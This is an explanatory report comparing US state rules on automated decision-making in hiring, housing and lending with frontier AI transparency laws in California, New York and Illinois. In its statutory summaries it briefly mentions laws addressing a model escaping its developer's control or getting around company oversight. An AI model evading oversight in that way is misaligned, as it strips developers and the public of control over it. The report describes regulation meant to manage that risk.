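# Automated decision-making rules and frontier AI transparency laws in the US states: overlaps, conflicts and gaps

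## What are the two kinds of law, and how can one company face both?

American states regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Automated-decision rules, most of which come from California, Colorado and Connecticut, govern businesses that use software to make or influence important decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview, a mortgage or an apartment. The frontier transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois require the few companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed no statute that overrides either group.

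An ordinary business will probably deal only with the automated decision-making rules. The companies that build the largest models can face both kinds of law, because they also hire staff, serve customers and sell their models to employers, banks and insurers.

### Regulating a use and regulating a model

An automated-decision rule applies to what a business does with software, even if the software is simple. *California makes waves* (2025), a summary of that state's new rules by the consulting firm PwC, says California's definition is broad enough to include rule-based scoring. A lender that uses a points formula to decide loan applications can therefore fall under the rules, though few people would call the formula AI. A frontier transparency law applies to the model itself, based on how much computing power was used to train it, regardless of whether customers use it to write poems or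 screen tenants.

The two kinds of law also address different harms. The automated-decision rules address unfair or unexplained decisions. For example, an applicant might lose a job because of a ranking, without learning that software produced it or having a chance to point out that the file contained somebody else's criminal record. The frontier laws address catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control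 of its developer or user.

Neither definition covers the harms that the other addresses. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects ten thousand applicants does great harm, but none of that harm is on New York's list. Helping someone design a pathogen is not a decision about anyone's job or loan. In its alert *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips draws the same contrast between the RAISE Act and the many state AI laws and proposals that deal with bias, discrimination and consumer decisions.

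The two kinds of law also apply to different parties. Automated-decision rules apply mainly to the business that makes the decision, though Colorado and Connecticut also place duties on the company that supplied the tool. Frontier laws apply to whoever trained the model, so an employer that only rents access to it has no duties under them.

The two kinds of law also differ in whom they inform. Automated-decision rules mainly inform the individual, through a notice before the decision and, in Colorado, an explanation after an unfavorable one. Frontier laws inform the public and the state. New York's legislators wrote in the act's findings that mandatory disclosures are necessary to give both "timely and accurate information". A rejected applicant can read the transparency report that a developer must publish with a new model, but it will give the model's release date, supported languages and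 intended uses, and nothing about the rejection. This division holds for most of what the laws require, although California businesses must also report to a state agency on the risk assessments they carry out, with the first filings due by April 1, 2028.

### The vocabulary

Under the New York and Illinois acts, a foundation model is one that a developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to many kinds of task. The models behind general chatbots are an example. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains, or starts to train, such a model. It is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500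 million in the previous calendar year.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's alert from July, says "only a handful" of models exceed the threshold, with analysts projecting about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

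California and Colorado define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) differently. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, counts a technology as ADMT if it processes personal information and its computations wholly or substantially take the place of human decision-making. The agency removed explicit references to AI from its definition. A commenter worried that companies could now avoid the rules by calling their algorithms AI, but the agency disagreed, because the rules cover any technology that meets the definition. Colorado's definition has a lower threshold. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), software that merely guides or assists a decision about an individual can be ADMT. It becomes covered ADMT, which carries duties, when a business uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. Consequential decisions are those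 about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

The two groups of laws define "developer" and "deploy" differently. In Colorado, a developer is a company that makes or sells covered ADMT, or a component meant for it, so a five-person software firm can qualify. A "frontier developer" must have trained, or begun to train, one of the world's largest models. A deployer in Colorado is a business that uses covered ADMT to make decisions about people, whereas in New York and Illinois, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party. A company doing business in Colorado that ranks its own job applicants with a model it has never released is therefore a deployer there, even though it has not deployed the model under New York's definition.

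### The laws and their dates

California finalized rules of both kinds within about a week. Its Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) on September 22, 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025). On September 29, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation.

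New York followed in December, then amended its act before it took effect. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois came last. Most of its provisions take effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor take effect a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

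| Law | State | Signed | In force | Regulated party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMT regulations | California | No signature (agency regulations, approved September 22, 2025) | January 1, 2026, including risk assessments; ADMT notice, opt-out and access duties from January 1, 2027 | Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions |
| SB 26-189 | Colorado | May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Deployers and developers of covered ADMT |
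| SB 5 | Connecticut | May 27, 2026 | In stages from October 1, 2026; notice duties cover job-decision tools deployed from October 1, 2027 | Deployers and developers of job-decision tools; frontier developers, as employers of whistleblowers |
| SB 53 | California | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers |
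| SB 315 | Illinois | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Frontier developers |

Four of the six rows include the date January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 a company in either group has only some of the legal duties it will have a month later.

Connecticut's statute belongs to both groups. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) regulates tools that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and it forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It does not require those developers to publish a safety framework or a transparency report, so it regulates them far less than the other three statutes do. The act has 39 sections and also covers companion chatbots, social media and layoff notices, according to *SB 5 in Five*, an overview by the Future of Privacy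 Forum, a privacy think tank.

### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's earlier law was much more demanding. The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, was the first state law on the use of AI in important decisions about people's jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers and deployers would have owed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or disability. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programs and complete impact assessments.

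The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with stated reservations. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes failed attempts to amend it in the regular and special sessions of 2025. The AI company xAI sued over it in April 2026. On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the start date of June 30, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a disclosure law.

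EPIC regretted the change, while the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), writing for companies that have to comply, called the new regime "lighter-touch". Both say the main requirements removed were the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to decisions that software influences, and under the new act, using ADMT is no defense to a claim under that law.

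California still requires a business to assess the risks before it uses ADMT for a significant decision, but Colorado no longer does. Compliance guides from before May 2026 are likely to be wrong on this point, because Colorado's impact assessments were still due to take effect then. California's requirement comes from privacy law and has the business weigh the benefits of using personal information against the risks to privacy, whereas Colorado's came from an act focused on discrimination.

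Frontier legislation was also scaled back. SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Fisher Phillips described New York's final act as narrower and less punitive than the version the legislature passed in June 2025. In both groups, legislators began with heavier obligations and ended with laws that mostly require disclosure. Illinois is the exception because its annual audit requirement goes beyond anything in California or New York.

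### Where the two groups meet

A company that complies with one group of laws must still comply with the other. The RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both add their duties to those under other laws, and complying with Colorado's act does not excuse a violation of any other law. A company can also be covered by the laws of states where it isn't based. Crowell & Moring read the frontier laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. Colorado's act covers job applicants who live in the state if the employer does business there.

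The simplest overlap occurs when a frontier developer uses its own model to evaluate its applicants or customers, for example by ranking résumés. The frontier laws already apply to the company because it trained the model. Ranking résumés also makes it a deployer in Colorado if the output affects who gets an interview, and brings it under California's ADMT rules if the ranking substantially replaces a recruiter's judgment. Colorado exempts a company from the separate duties of a developer if it builds ADMT for internal purposes and doesn't offer it to anyone else for such decisions, because it has no outside customer to inform. New York's act also covers internal use, but for an unrelated reason. It requires a large frontier developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model it runs in-house will get around the company's oversight.

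A frontier developer can also sell a model for these decisions, such as a version it configures and advertises for tenant screening. It then becomes a developer under Colorado's act and must describe to each deployer the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. If the product is for hiring, Connecticut requires the seller to give the employer the information it needs for its own notices. The frontier laws require a public transparency report on the underlying model, and that report must also state intended uses.

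In the remaining case, the frontier developer supplies a general model and another company builds the decision tool. Suppose a small software firm rents access to the model, builds a résumé ranker on it and sells the ranker to an employer in Denver. Under Colorado's act, the employer is the deployer and the software firm is a developer, even if it has never trained a model. The company that trained the model is a frontier developer. Colorado's act also treats it as a developer of the ranker if its component is designed, marketed or contracted for use in covered ADMT, but not if the component ended up in such a tool without its actual knowledge.

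## What must a California business assess, disclose and offer when software decides about people?

If the employer that bought the résumé ranker were in Sacramento instead of Denver, its duties would depend mostly on how its recruiters used the ranking. California's ADMT rules apply when software replaces human judgment. If recruiters study the ranking, check it against the applications and can overrule it, the employer doesn't have to tell applicants about it under those rules. If they reject the bottom half of the list without reading those applications, the employer must give applicants notice beforehand and an explanation on request. It may also have to let them opt out or appeal to a human, though the exceptions for hiring are broad.

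The rules are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy statute. The full text is in CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). CPPA is the formal abbreviation for CalPrivacy.

### Which businesses must comply

The regulations bind a "business" as the CCPA defines it. That means a for-profit company that does business in California, handles residents' personal information and meets at least one of three tests in the state's Civil Code:

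- It has annual gross revenue above $25 million, a figure that rises with inflation and reached $26.625 million in January 2025.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.
- It earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A landlord with a dozen apartments and a subscription to a tenant-screening service is usually too small to be covered. Government bodies and many nonprofits are not covered either. "Consumer" means any California resident, so employees and job applicants have the same rights as customers. An insurance company must follow the regulations for its own employees and job applicants, but not for information governed by the state's Insurance Code, such as the details of a fire claim.

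### When software counts as deciding

Under California's definition of ADMT, technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement, the CPPA text requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the result. A recruiter who follows a score without understanding it does not meet this standard, nor does a clerk who can see that a rejection is wrong but has no power to reverse it.

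Rankings are a harder case. Suppose software ranks 600 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 40 files. A person decided on those 40, but nobody analyzed anything about the other 560, and on a plain reading of the regulations the software rejected them. The regulations give no example like this, so an employer takes a legal risk if it treats the whole process as human because a recruiter read 40 files.

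Calculators, databases, spreadsheets and spellcheckers are not ADMT as long as they do not replace human decision-making. This exclusion therefore does not cover a spreadsheet formula that rejects loan applicants by itself.

Using ADMT creates notice, opt-out and access duties only when the business makes a significant decision with it, meaning one that results in the provision or denial of something in these five areas:

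| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Financial or lending services | Credit and loans, money transfers, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, installment plans |
| Housing | Any home or sleeping place, permanent or temporary |
| Education | Admission, degrees and certificates, suspension, expulsion |
| Work, including independent contracting | Hiring, allocation of work, pay and benefits, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination |
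| Health care | Diagnosis, prevention and treatment of disease, and assessment or care of a person's health |

California's rules cover approvals as well as denials. They do not cover advertising, or turning down a tenant solely because the unit is taken or the payment failed. California's list also omits insurance, which Colorado's includes.

### The risk assessment

The assessment duty is wider than the rest of the ADMT rules, because most of its triggers have nothing to do with who makes the decision. Under the CPPA regulations, a business must assess the risks to privacy before doing any of the following:

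1. Selling personal information or sharing it, which in the CCPA means passing it on for advertising based on people's activity across different websites and services.
2. Processing sensitive personal information, such as health data, precise location, immigration status or union membership. Employers need no assessment for using their workers' data solely for routine purposes such as payroll and benefits.
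3. Using ADMT for a significant decision.
4. Using automated processing to infer traits such as ability, reliability, health or behavior from the systematic observation of job applicants, workers or students.
5. Using automated processing to infer such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, for example a clinic, a shelter, a union office or a place of worship.
6. Processing personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognizes faces or emotions, verifies identity or profiles people by their bodies.

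A company can therefore fall outside the third trigger and still have to do an assessment. If a warehouse films its staff continuously and software scores their reliability, the fourth trigger applies even if a manager carefully considers every decision that follows. The sixth trigger covers companies that build such tools for others. A supplier of ADMT trained on personal information must also give its business customers the facts they need for their own assessments.

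The business must start the assessment by stating a specific purpose; the regulations give "to improve our services" as an example that is too vague. The business then identifies the categories of personal information and the minimum it needs. It also describes how it will collect and use the information, where the information comes from, how long it will keep it, roughly how many people it concerns, what it will tell them and which other companies will receive the data. For ADMT, the business must also explain the system's logic, the assumptions and limitations of that logic, the output, and how it will use the output in the decision.

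The business then weighs benefits against harms. It identifies the benefits to itself, the individual, other stakeholders and the public, and the harms to privacy and their causes. Privacy has a broad meaning here, and the suggested harms include unlawful discrimination, lower pay based on profiling, stigma and emotional distress. The business also records its planned safeguards and whether it will go ahead.

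Employees whose jobs involve the processing must take part in the assessment, while consulting outside experts or consumer groups is optional. Someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment, and the report must give the names and positions of everyone who did, except legal counsel. A business can reuse work it did for another law if it adds anything California requires that is missing. The employment law firm Littler gives the example of impact assessments that companies write under European privacy law.

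Two features weaken the assessment duty. The stated goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the operative steps only require the business to record whether it will proceed. The business must also identify the benefits and harms, but the required contents of the written report include neither, so a report could meet the definition while omitting what a regulator would probably most want to read.

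The deadlines depend on when the processing began:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Processing that starts on or after January 1, 2026 | Assessment before it starts |
| Processing that started earlier and continues | Assessment by December 31, 2027 |
| A change that adds or increases harm, or weakens a safeguard | Update as soon as feasible, within 45 calendar days at most |
| No such change | Review at least every three years |
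| Assessments done in 2026 and 2027 | Filing with CalPrivacy by April 1, 2028 |
| Assessments done in any later year | Filing by April 1 of the following year |

The published regulations have a bracketed blank in place of the date that separates the first two rows. That date is January 1, 2026, the effective date on the California Privacy Protection Agency's rulemaking page.

Oddly, the timetable lets businesses disclose older tools before they finish assessing the risks. A lender that has used the same automated system since 2024 must tell applicants about it by January 1, 2027, when the ADMT duties start, but has almost another year to finish its risk assessment. A lender that adopted an identical system in March 2026 should have completed the assessment before using it.

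The filing contains a contact person, the period covered, the number of assessments for each trigger and the categories of personal information involved. A member of executive management who is responsible for the assessments must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out. In 2028, CalPrivacy will therefore learn how many assessments a company did but not their conclusions, unless it demands the reports. CalPrivacy and the state attorney general can each demand them at any time, and the business then has 30 calendar days to comply. The business must keep each assessment for five years after completing it or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

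### The notice before the decision

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give each person a pre-use notice. Under the CPPA regulations, the business must give this notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process with ADMT. For a job applicant, that normally means on the application form or earlier. If the business already holds the information for another reason, it must give the notice before processing that information with ADMT.

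The notice must name the specific decision, because a phrase like "make a significant decision" is too vague to inform people. It must explain in plain language which kinds of personal information affect the output, what form the output takes (a score, for instance) and how the business uses it. If a person plays a part too small to count as human involvement, the notice must say what that person does. It must also describe the right of access and the ban on retaliation. Finally, it must explain either how to opt out and what happens to people who do, or why no opt-out is available.

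Businesses may leave out of the notice any trade secrets and details that would help people commit fraud or defeat security. They may also include the notice in the general privacy notice that the CCPA already requires when they collect information, and one notice can cover several tools or purposes. For example, an employer that screens résumés with one program and analyzes recorded interviews with another can describe both together. Combining notices reduces paperwork, but it may put the passage on automated decisions deep in a document that few applicants finish, although the regulations require the notice to be presented prominently and conspicuously.

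### Opting out, appealing, and the exceptions

By default, people have a right to refuse automated decisions, and a business must offer at least two ways to opt out. If the business deals with people online, one of these must be a form behind a clearly titled link in the notice. A cookie banner is not enough by itself. The business can't require an account or formal proof of identity. If a person opts out before the system has processed their information, the business must not start processing it. If the request comes later, the business has 15 business days to stop and must tell its service providers to stop too. It then has to wait a year before asking the person to reconsider. The opt-out rules don't require the business to redo a decision the software has already made, so the right is most useful to people who read the notice before the decision is made.

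A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider whatever the person submits and be able to overturn the decision. The business must acknowledge the appeal within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, or within 90 if it explains the delay.

For most businesses, offering an appeal looks easier than offering an opt-out. They only have to deal with people who contest a result, rather than run a parallel process for anyone who asks. An appeal protects individuals less, because the software still makes the first decision. The time limits can also defeat the purpose of an appeal, since a tenant who wins after 80 days has probably had to find another apartment.

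A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for some decisions about work and education. An employer or a school can rely on an exception for hiring or admission if it uses the ADMT solely to assess a person's ability to perform in the job or program. A parallel exception covers ADMT that an employer uses solely to allocate work or set pay. Both exceptions also require that the tool works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The CPPA text prescribes no particular test for this, and the business decides for itself whether the tool qualifies, at least until someone challenges that decision.

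These exceptions probably cover much of the ordinary use of hiring software. But the regulations' definition of performance at work excludes union membership, interest in other jobs and a worker's off-duty location, so a tool that scored applicants on how likely they were to join a union would presumably not qualify. There is no such exception for promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, or for loans, housing and health care, so the business must provide the opt-out or the appeal in those areas.

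An exception excuses a business only from offering the opt-out. The Sacramento employer that uses software to reject applicants must still give them the notice, say in the notice which exception it is relying on, and answer requests for access.

### The explanation afterwards

A person can ask a business how it used ADMT on them. The business must explain the specific purpose, the logic, and the outcome, including how it used the output in the decision and what any human contributed. The explanation of the logic must let the person understand how the system turned their information into their result, so a general description of the product would not be enough. If the business plans to reuse the output for another significant decision, it must explain that too.

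The time limits are the same as for appeals, but here the business must verify who is asking. It may again withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive details. An employer that has used a tool on the same person more than four times in a year, as it might with weekly shift-scheduling software, can summarize the outputs and the main factors behind them. Businesses that handle the personal information of ten million or more consumers in a year must also publish annual counts of the access and opt-out requests they received, granted and denied.

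The access right's weakness is that people must request the information, and a rejected borrower who never read the pre-use notice is unlikely to know they can.

### What the earlier drafts covered

CalPrivacy began inviting comments in February 2023 and finished two and a half years later with a narrower rule than it had first drafted. A March draft (CPPA, 2024) also treated technology as ADMT if it "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. Under that wording, the rules would still have applied to the Sacramento employer if its recruiters read the files but relied mainly on the ranking.

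The agency published its formal proposal in November 2024. It extended the comment period to February 19, 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires, according to the CPPA's statement of reasons for the final rules, and issued a modified text that May. The board unanimously approved the final version on July 24. By then, Governor Newsom had commented on the rules and the agency had removed behavioral advertising from the ADMT provisions, according to a law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025). Behavioral advertising can still require a risk assessment, as in the regulations' example of a budgeting app that uses its customers' financial details to show them payday-loan advertisements on other websites.

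Business groups had pushed for cuts. In February 2025, CalChamber (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, objected in comments that the draft conflicted with rights and exemptions already in the statute. Breadth was also a reasonable concern, because the March 2024 draft exempted spreadsheets only if they did not substantially facilitate a decision, and much office work involves making decisions with spreadsheets.

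The argument for the broader wording is that people tend to go along with a score once they have seen it. The final test partly addresses this, since a reviewer who merely goes along has not analyzed anything. But applicants cannot see whether a recruiter really analyzed their file. The business judges its own process, and if it concludes that a human was involved, it sends no ADMT notice that might lead anyone to question that conclusion. This would have mattered much less under the March 2024 wording, because reliance on the score would have been enough to trigger the rules.

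### Discipline and dismissal under SB 947

California's legislature has since returned to something like the broader idea for decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers these decisions and takes effect on July 1, 2027. Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, together with other workplace measures. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that these include restrictions on AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions.

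The act forbids an employer from relying *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state had such a ban. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide to the bill by the employment law firm CDF Labor Law, explains that the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other supporting information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations and witness interviews. The employer may not rely on output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

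The employee gets a written notice along with the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result. It must also name someone to contact and explain the employee's right to a description of their own data that the system used. The act also bars employers from using these systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers.

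SB 947 is broader than CalPrivacy's rules because it applies to public and private employers of any size and its definition of an automated decision system includes tools that only facilitate a human decision. For example, a supervisor who dismisses a driver mainly because of a safety score, after studying the score and the driver's file, has probably not used ADMT under CalPrivacy's rules. From July 2027, SB 947 will require corroboration and a notice for the same dismissal.

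The timing of the two regimes is also awkward. From January 1, 2027, CalPrivacy's rules allow a business to let software alone dismiss an employee if the business gives the pre-use notice and offers an opt-out or an appeal. Six months later, SB 947 prohibits such dismissals. An employer that built an appeals process for fully automated dismissals would therefore have only about six months of dismissals to use it for.

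It is less clear whether one notice can satisfy both laws. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a legislative tracker page, an employer that complies with the act's notice requirements need not comply with "substantially similar" ones in other state laws, with some exceptions. CalPrivacy's pre-use notice comes before the decision and describes a system in general, while SB 947's comes afterwards and concerns one employee. The two don't seem substantially similar, so the cautious course is to give both whenever both laws apply.

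The bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature, much as the regulations had. Earlier digests reproduced by CalMatters describe a version that would have let workers sue, covered the "deactivation" of workers as well as dismissal, and entitled them to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The enacted version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and entitles workers to a description of that data instead of a copy. Unions can waive the act in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

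The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 947* (2026), granted that automated systems can work at a speed and scale no human can match, but called it hazardous to rely on them for life-changing decisions without proper safeguards. CalChamber led the opposition and complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because whether the corroboration and notice duties apply depends on whether a business relies primarily on a score or merely considers it, and most offices don't record how much weight they gave a score.

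### Discrimination law

SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, and CalPrivacy's rules often allow employers to withhold the opt-out in hiring, but discrimination law still applies. The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated systems in employment have been in force since October 1, 2025, according to CDF Labor Law. They apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to software that makes employment decisions or helps a human make them, so involving a recruiter doesn't exempt an employer. The Act covers employers with five or more employees.

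The regulations require employers to keep the data from these systems for four years. They also make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when an applicant or employee brings a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, which CalPrivacy's rules mostly do not. Testing also matters for the hiring exception, which is available only if the tool does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that has never tested its résumé ranker will have little evidence that the tool meets this condition if a rejected applicant disputes it.

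## How do Colorado, Connecticut and other states regulate automated decisions?

Colorado's law covers decisions that a person makes but software has shaped, which California's rules mostly don't cover. From January 1, 2027, the Denver employer with the résumé ranker must tell applicants about the tool even if a recruiter makes every final choice, unless the employer can show that the ranking played only a minor part. It must also write to each rejected applicant within 30 days, even if the applicant doesn't ask. Connecticut and Illinois have similar laws that cover only jobs.

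### Which tools and decisions Colorado covers

Colorado's SB 26-189 imposes duties on businesses that use automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Under the enacted text, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" factor (in ordinary legal usage, more than trivial) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or narrowing the choice. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

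The act also excludes tools used solely to summarize, organize, translate or draft material for human review. A program that condenses each résumé to five lines is therefore excluded. If the program also labels each summary "strong match" or "weak match", it is classifying the applicants, and the exclusion no longer applies.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), writing in *A view from DC* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that Colorado has no equivalent of California's revenue and data thresholds and also covers nonprofits. The landlord with a dozen apartments is usually too small for California's rules but has to comply with Colorado's.

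The act applies in seven "covered domains", several of which have large exemptions:

| Domain | What it includes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Enrollment and educational opportunities | Schools under the federal student-records law can use their existing notice and review procedures |
| Employment | Jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship | Independent contracting is outside |
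| Housing | Lease or purchase of a home in Colorado | None specific to housing |
| Finance | Financial and lending services | A federal credit notice can double as Colorado's if it meets Colorado's requirements |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims | Insurers under Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business |
| Health care | Health-care services | Organizations under the federal health-privacy law (HIPAA) are mostly exempt, except as employers; medical devices under federal oversight are exempt |
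| Government | Essential services and public benefits, including renewals | None specific to benefits |

In practice, the act will probably matter most for jobs, housing and credit, because the exemptions remove much of insurance and health care.

Besides refusals, adverse outcomes include materially worse terms than similar people receive, if the difference is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. The state's Attorney General published draft rules in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which include the example of a tenant with little recent rental history. Software sets the tenant's deposit at $2,500, although the landlord has charged others as little as $1,500 for an apartment of the same size.

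The act excludes routine scheduling, customer-service triage, advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention, so a bank that freezes a customer's account after a fraud alert probably won't have to give the customer the act's disclosures.

### Which text governs

The act required the Attorney General to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and allowed rules defining "materially influence". The Attorney General's office collected informal comments until July 13, according to its rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It published a draft on August 11, 2026 and a revised draft on October 6, held a hearing on October 26, and adopted rules on November 19. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, published in a newsletter for recruiters, and adds that the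 text is not yet final.

The statute governs every consequential decision made on or after January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) says that this start date depends on the Attorney General finishing the rules in time, but the enacted text has no such condition. An employer that ranks applicants in December 2026 and rejects them in January 2027 should therefore assume that the statute applies.

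The November rules are the ones to plan by, since the August draft has no force. The draft is still useful because its many worked examples show how the state's lawyers read the act, but a business should check any detail in it against the November text before basing a form or procedure on it. According to Staney, a court order in xAI's lawsuit has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

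### When a ranking counts as an influence

Much of the argument over the rules was about the phrase "de minimis". In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions and invited comments on which to adopt. Under the broader version of the law, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, and being outweighed by other factors was not enough to make it so. Under the narrower version, a factor was de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", and a business could argue this when independent information had played a significantly larger role.

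If a manager bases 15 percent of a promotion decision on an AI score and the rest on interviews and past reviews, the broader version would cover the tool, because 15 percent is not trivial. Under the substantial-factor version, the employer has a good argument that the tool is not covered.

The department chose the substantial-factor version in October. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The department's reading is generous to business, because "de minimis" ordinarily means trivial and legislators could have written a substantial-factor test if they had wanted one.

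The rules are less favorable to businesses on proof. The August and October drafts presumed that a rank, score or recommendation had materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. The business could rebut this presumption with evidence. Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently agrees with the software triggers it, and a more accurate tool triggers it more often.

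The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, seems to have dropped the requirement that the decision match the software's output. Dropping the requirement while keeping the presumption makes the presumption cover more decisions, though a business can now cite a decision that goes against the software in rebuttal. The Chamber had asked the department to drop the requirement, but it also wanted the presumption replaced with a test of the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independence.

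Crenshaw's point about correlation is correct, but the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and only the business has any. A rejected applicant, for example, can't find out how long a recruiter spent on a file.

Under the adopted rules, an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach a different result. Under the October draft, a business could also rebut it with evidence of a hard cut-off that it applied consistently, such as a minimum grade average. The Chamber wanted the act to exclude simple cut-off rules altogether because such tools exercise no discretion. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead urged stronger rules in comments for the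 October hearing.

### What the business must tell people

Before using covered ADMT, a deployer must give people a clear and conspicuous notice that the technology plays a part in a decision affecting them, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough, such as a link beside the button that submits a job application. Two sentences might satisfy the act, whereas California's pre-use notice has to be much longer.

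Colorado puts the detail after the decision. Within 30 days of making a decision with an adverse outcome, the deployer must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the ADMT played in it;
- a simple process for requesting the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied the necessary information;
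- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them.

A deployer may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person that it has withheld something.

The statute does not expressly require businesses to disclose the reasons for a decision, but the Colorado Department of Law added that requirement in its August draft. The draft required businesses to state the principal reasons specifically, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards." If a reason rested on an inference, such as a guess about someone's income from an address and work history, the business had to identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason rested on a score, the business had to disclose the score. It also had to disclose any fact that had caused an automatic denial, such as a three-year-old felony conviction.

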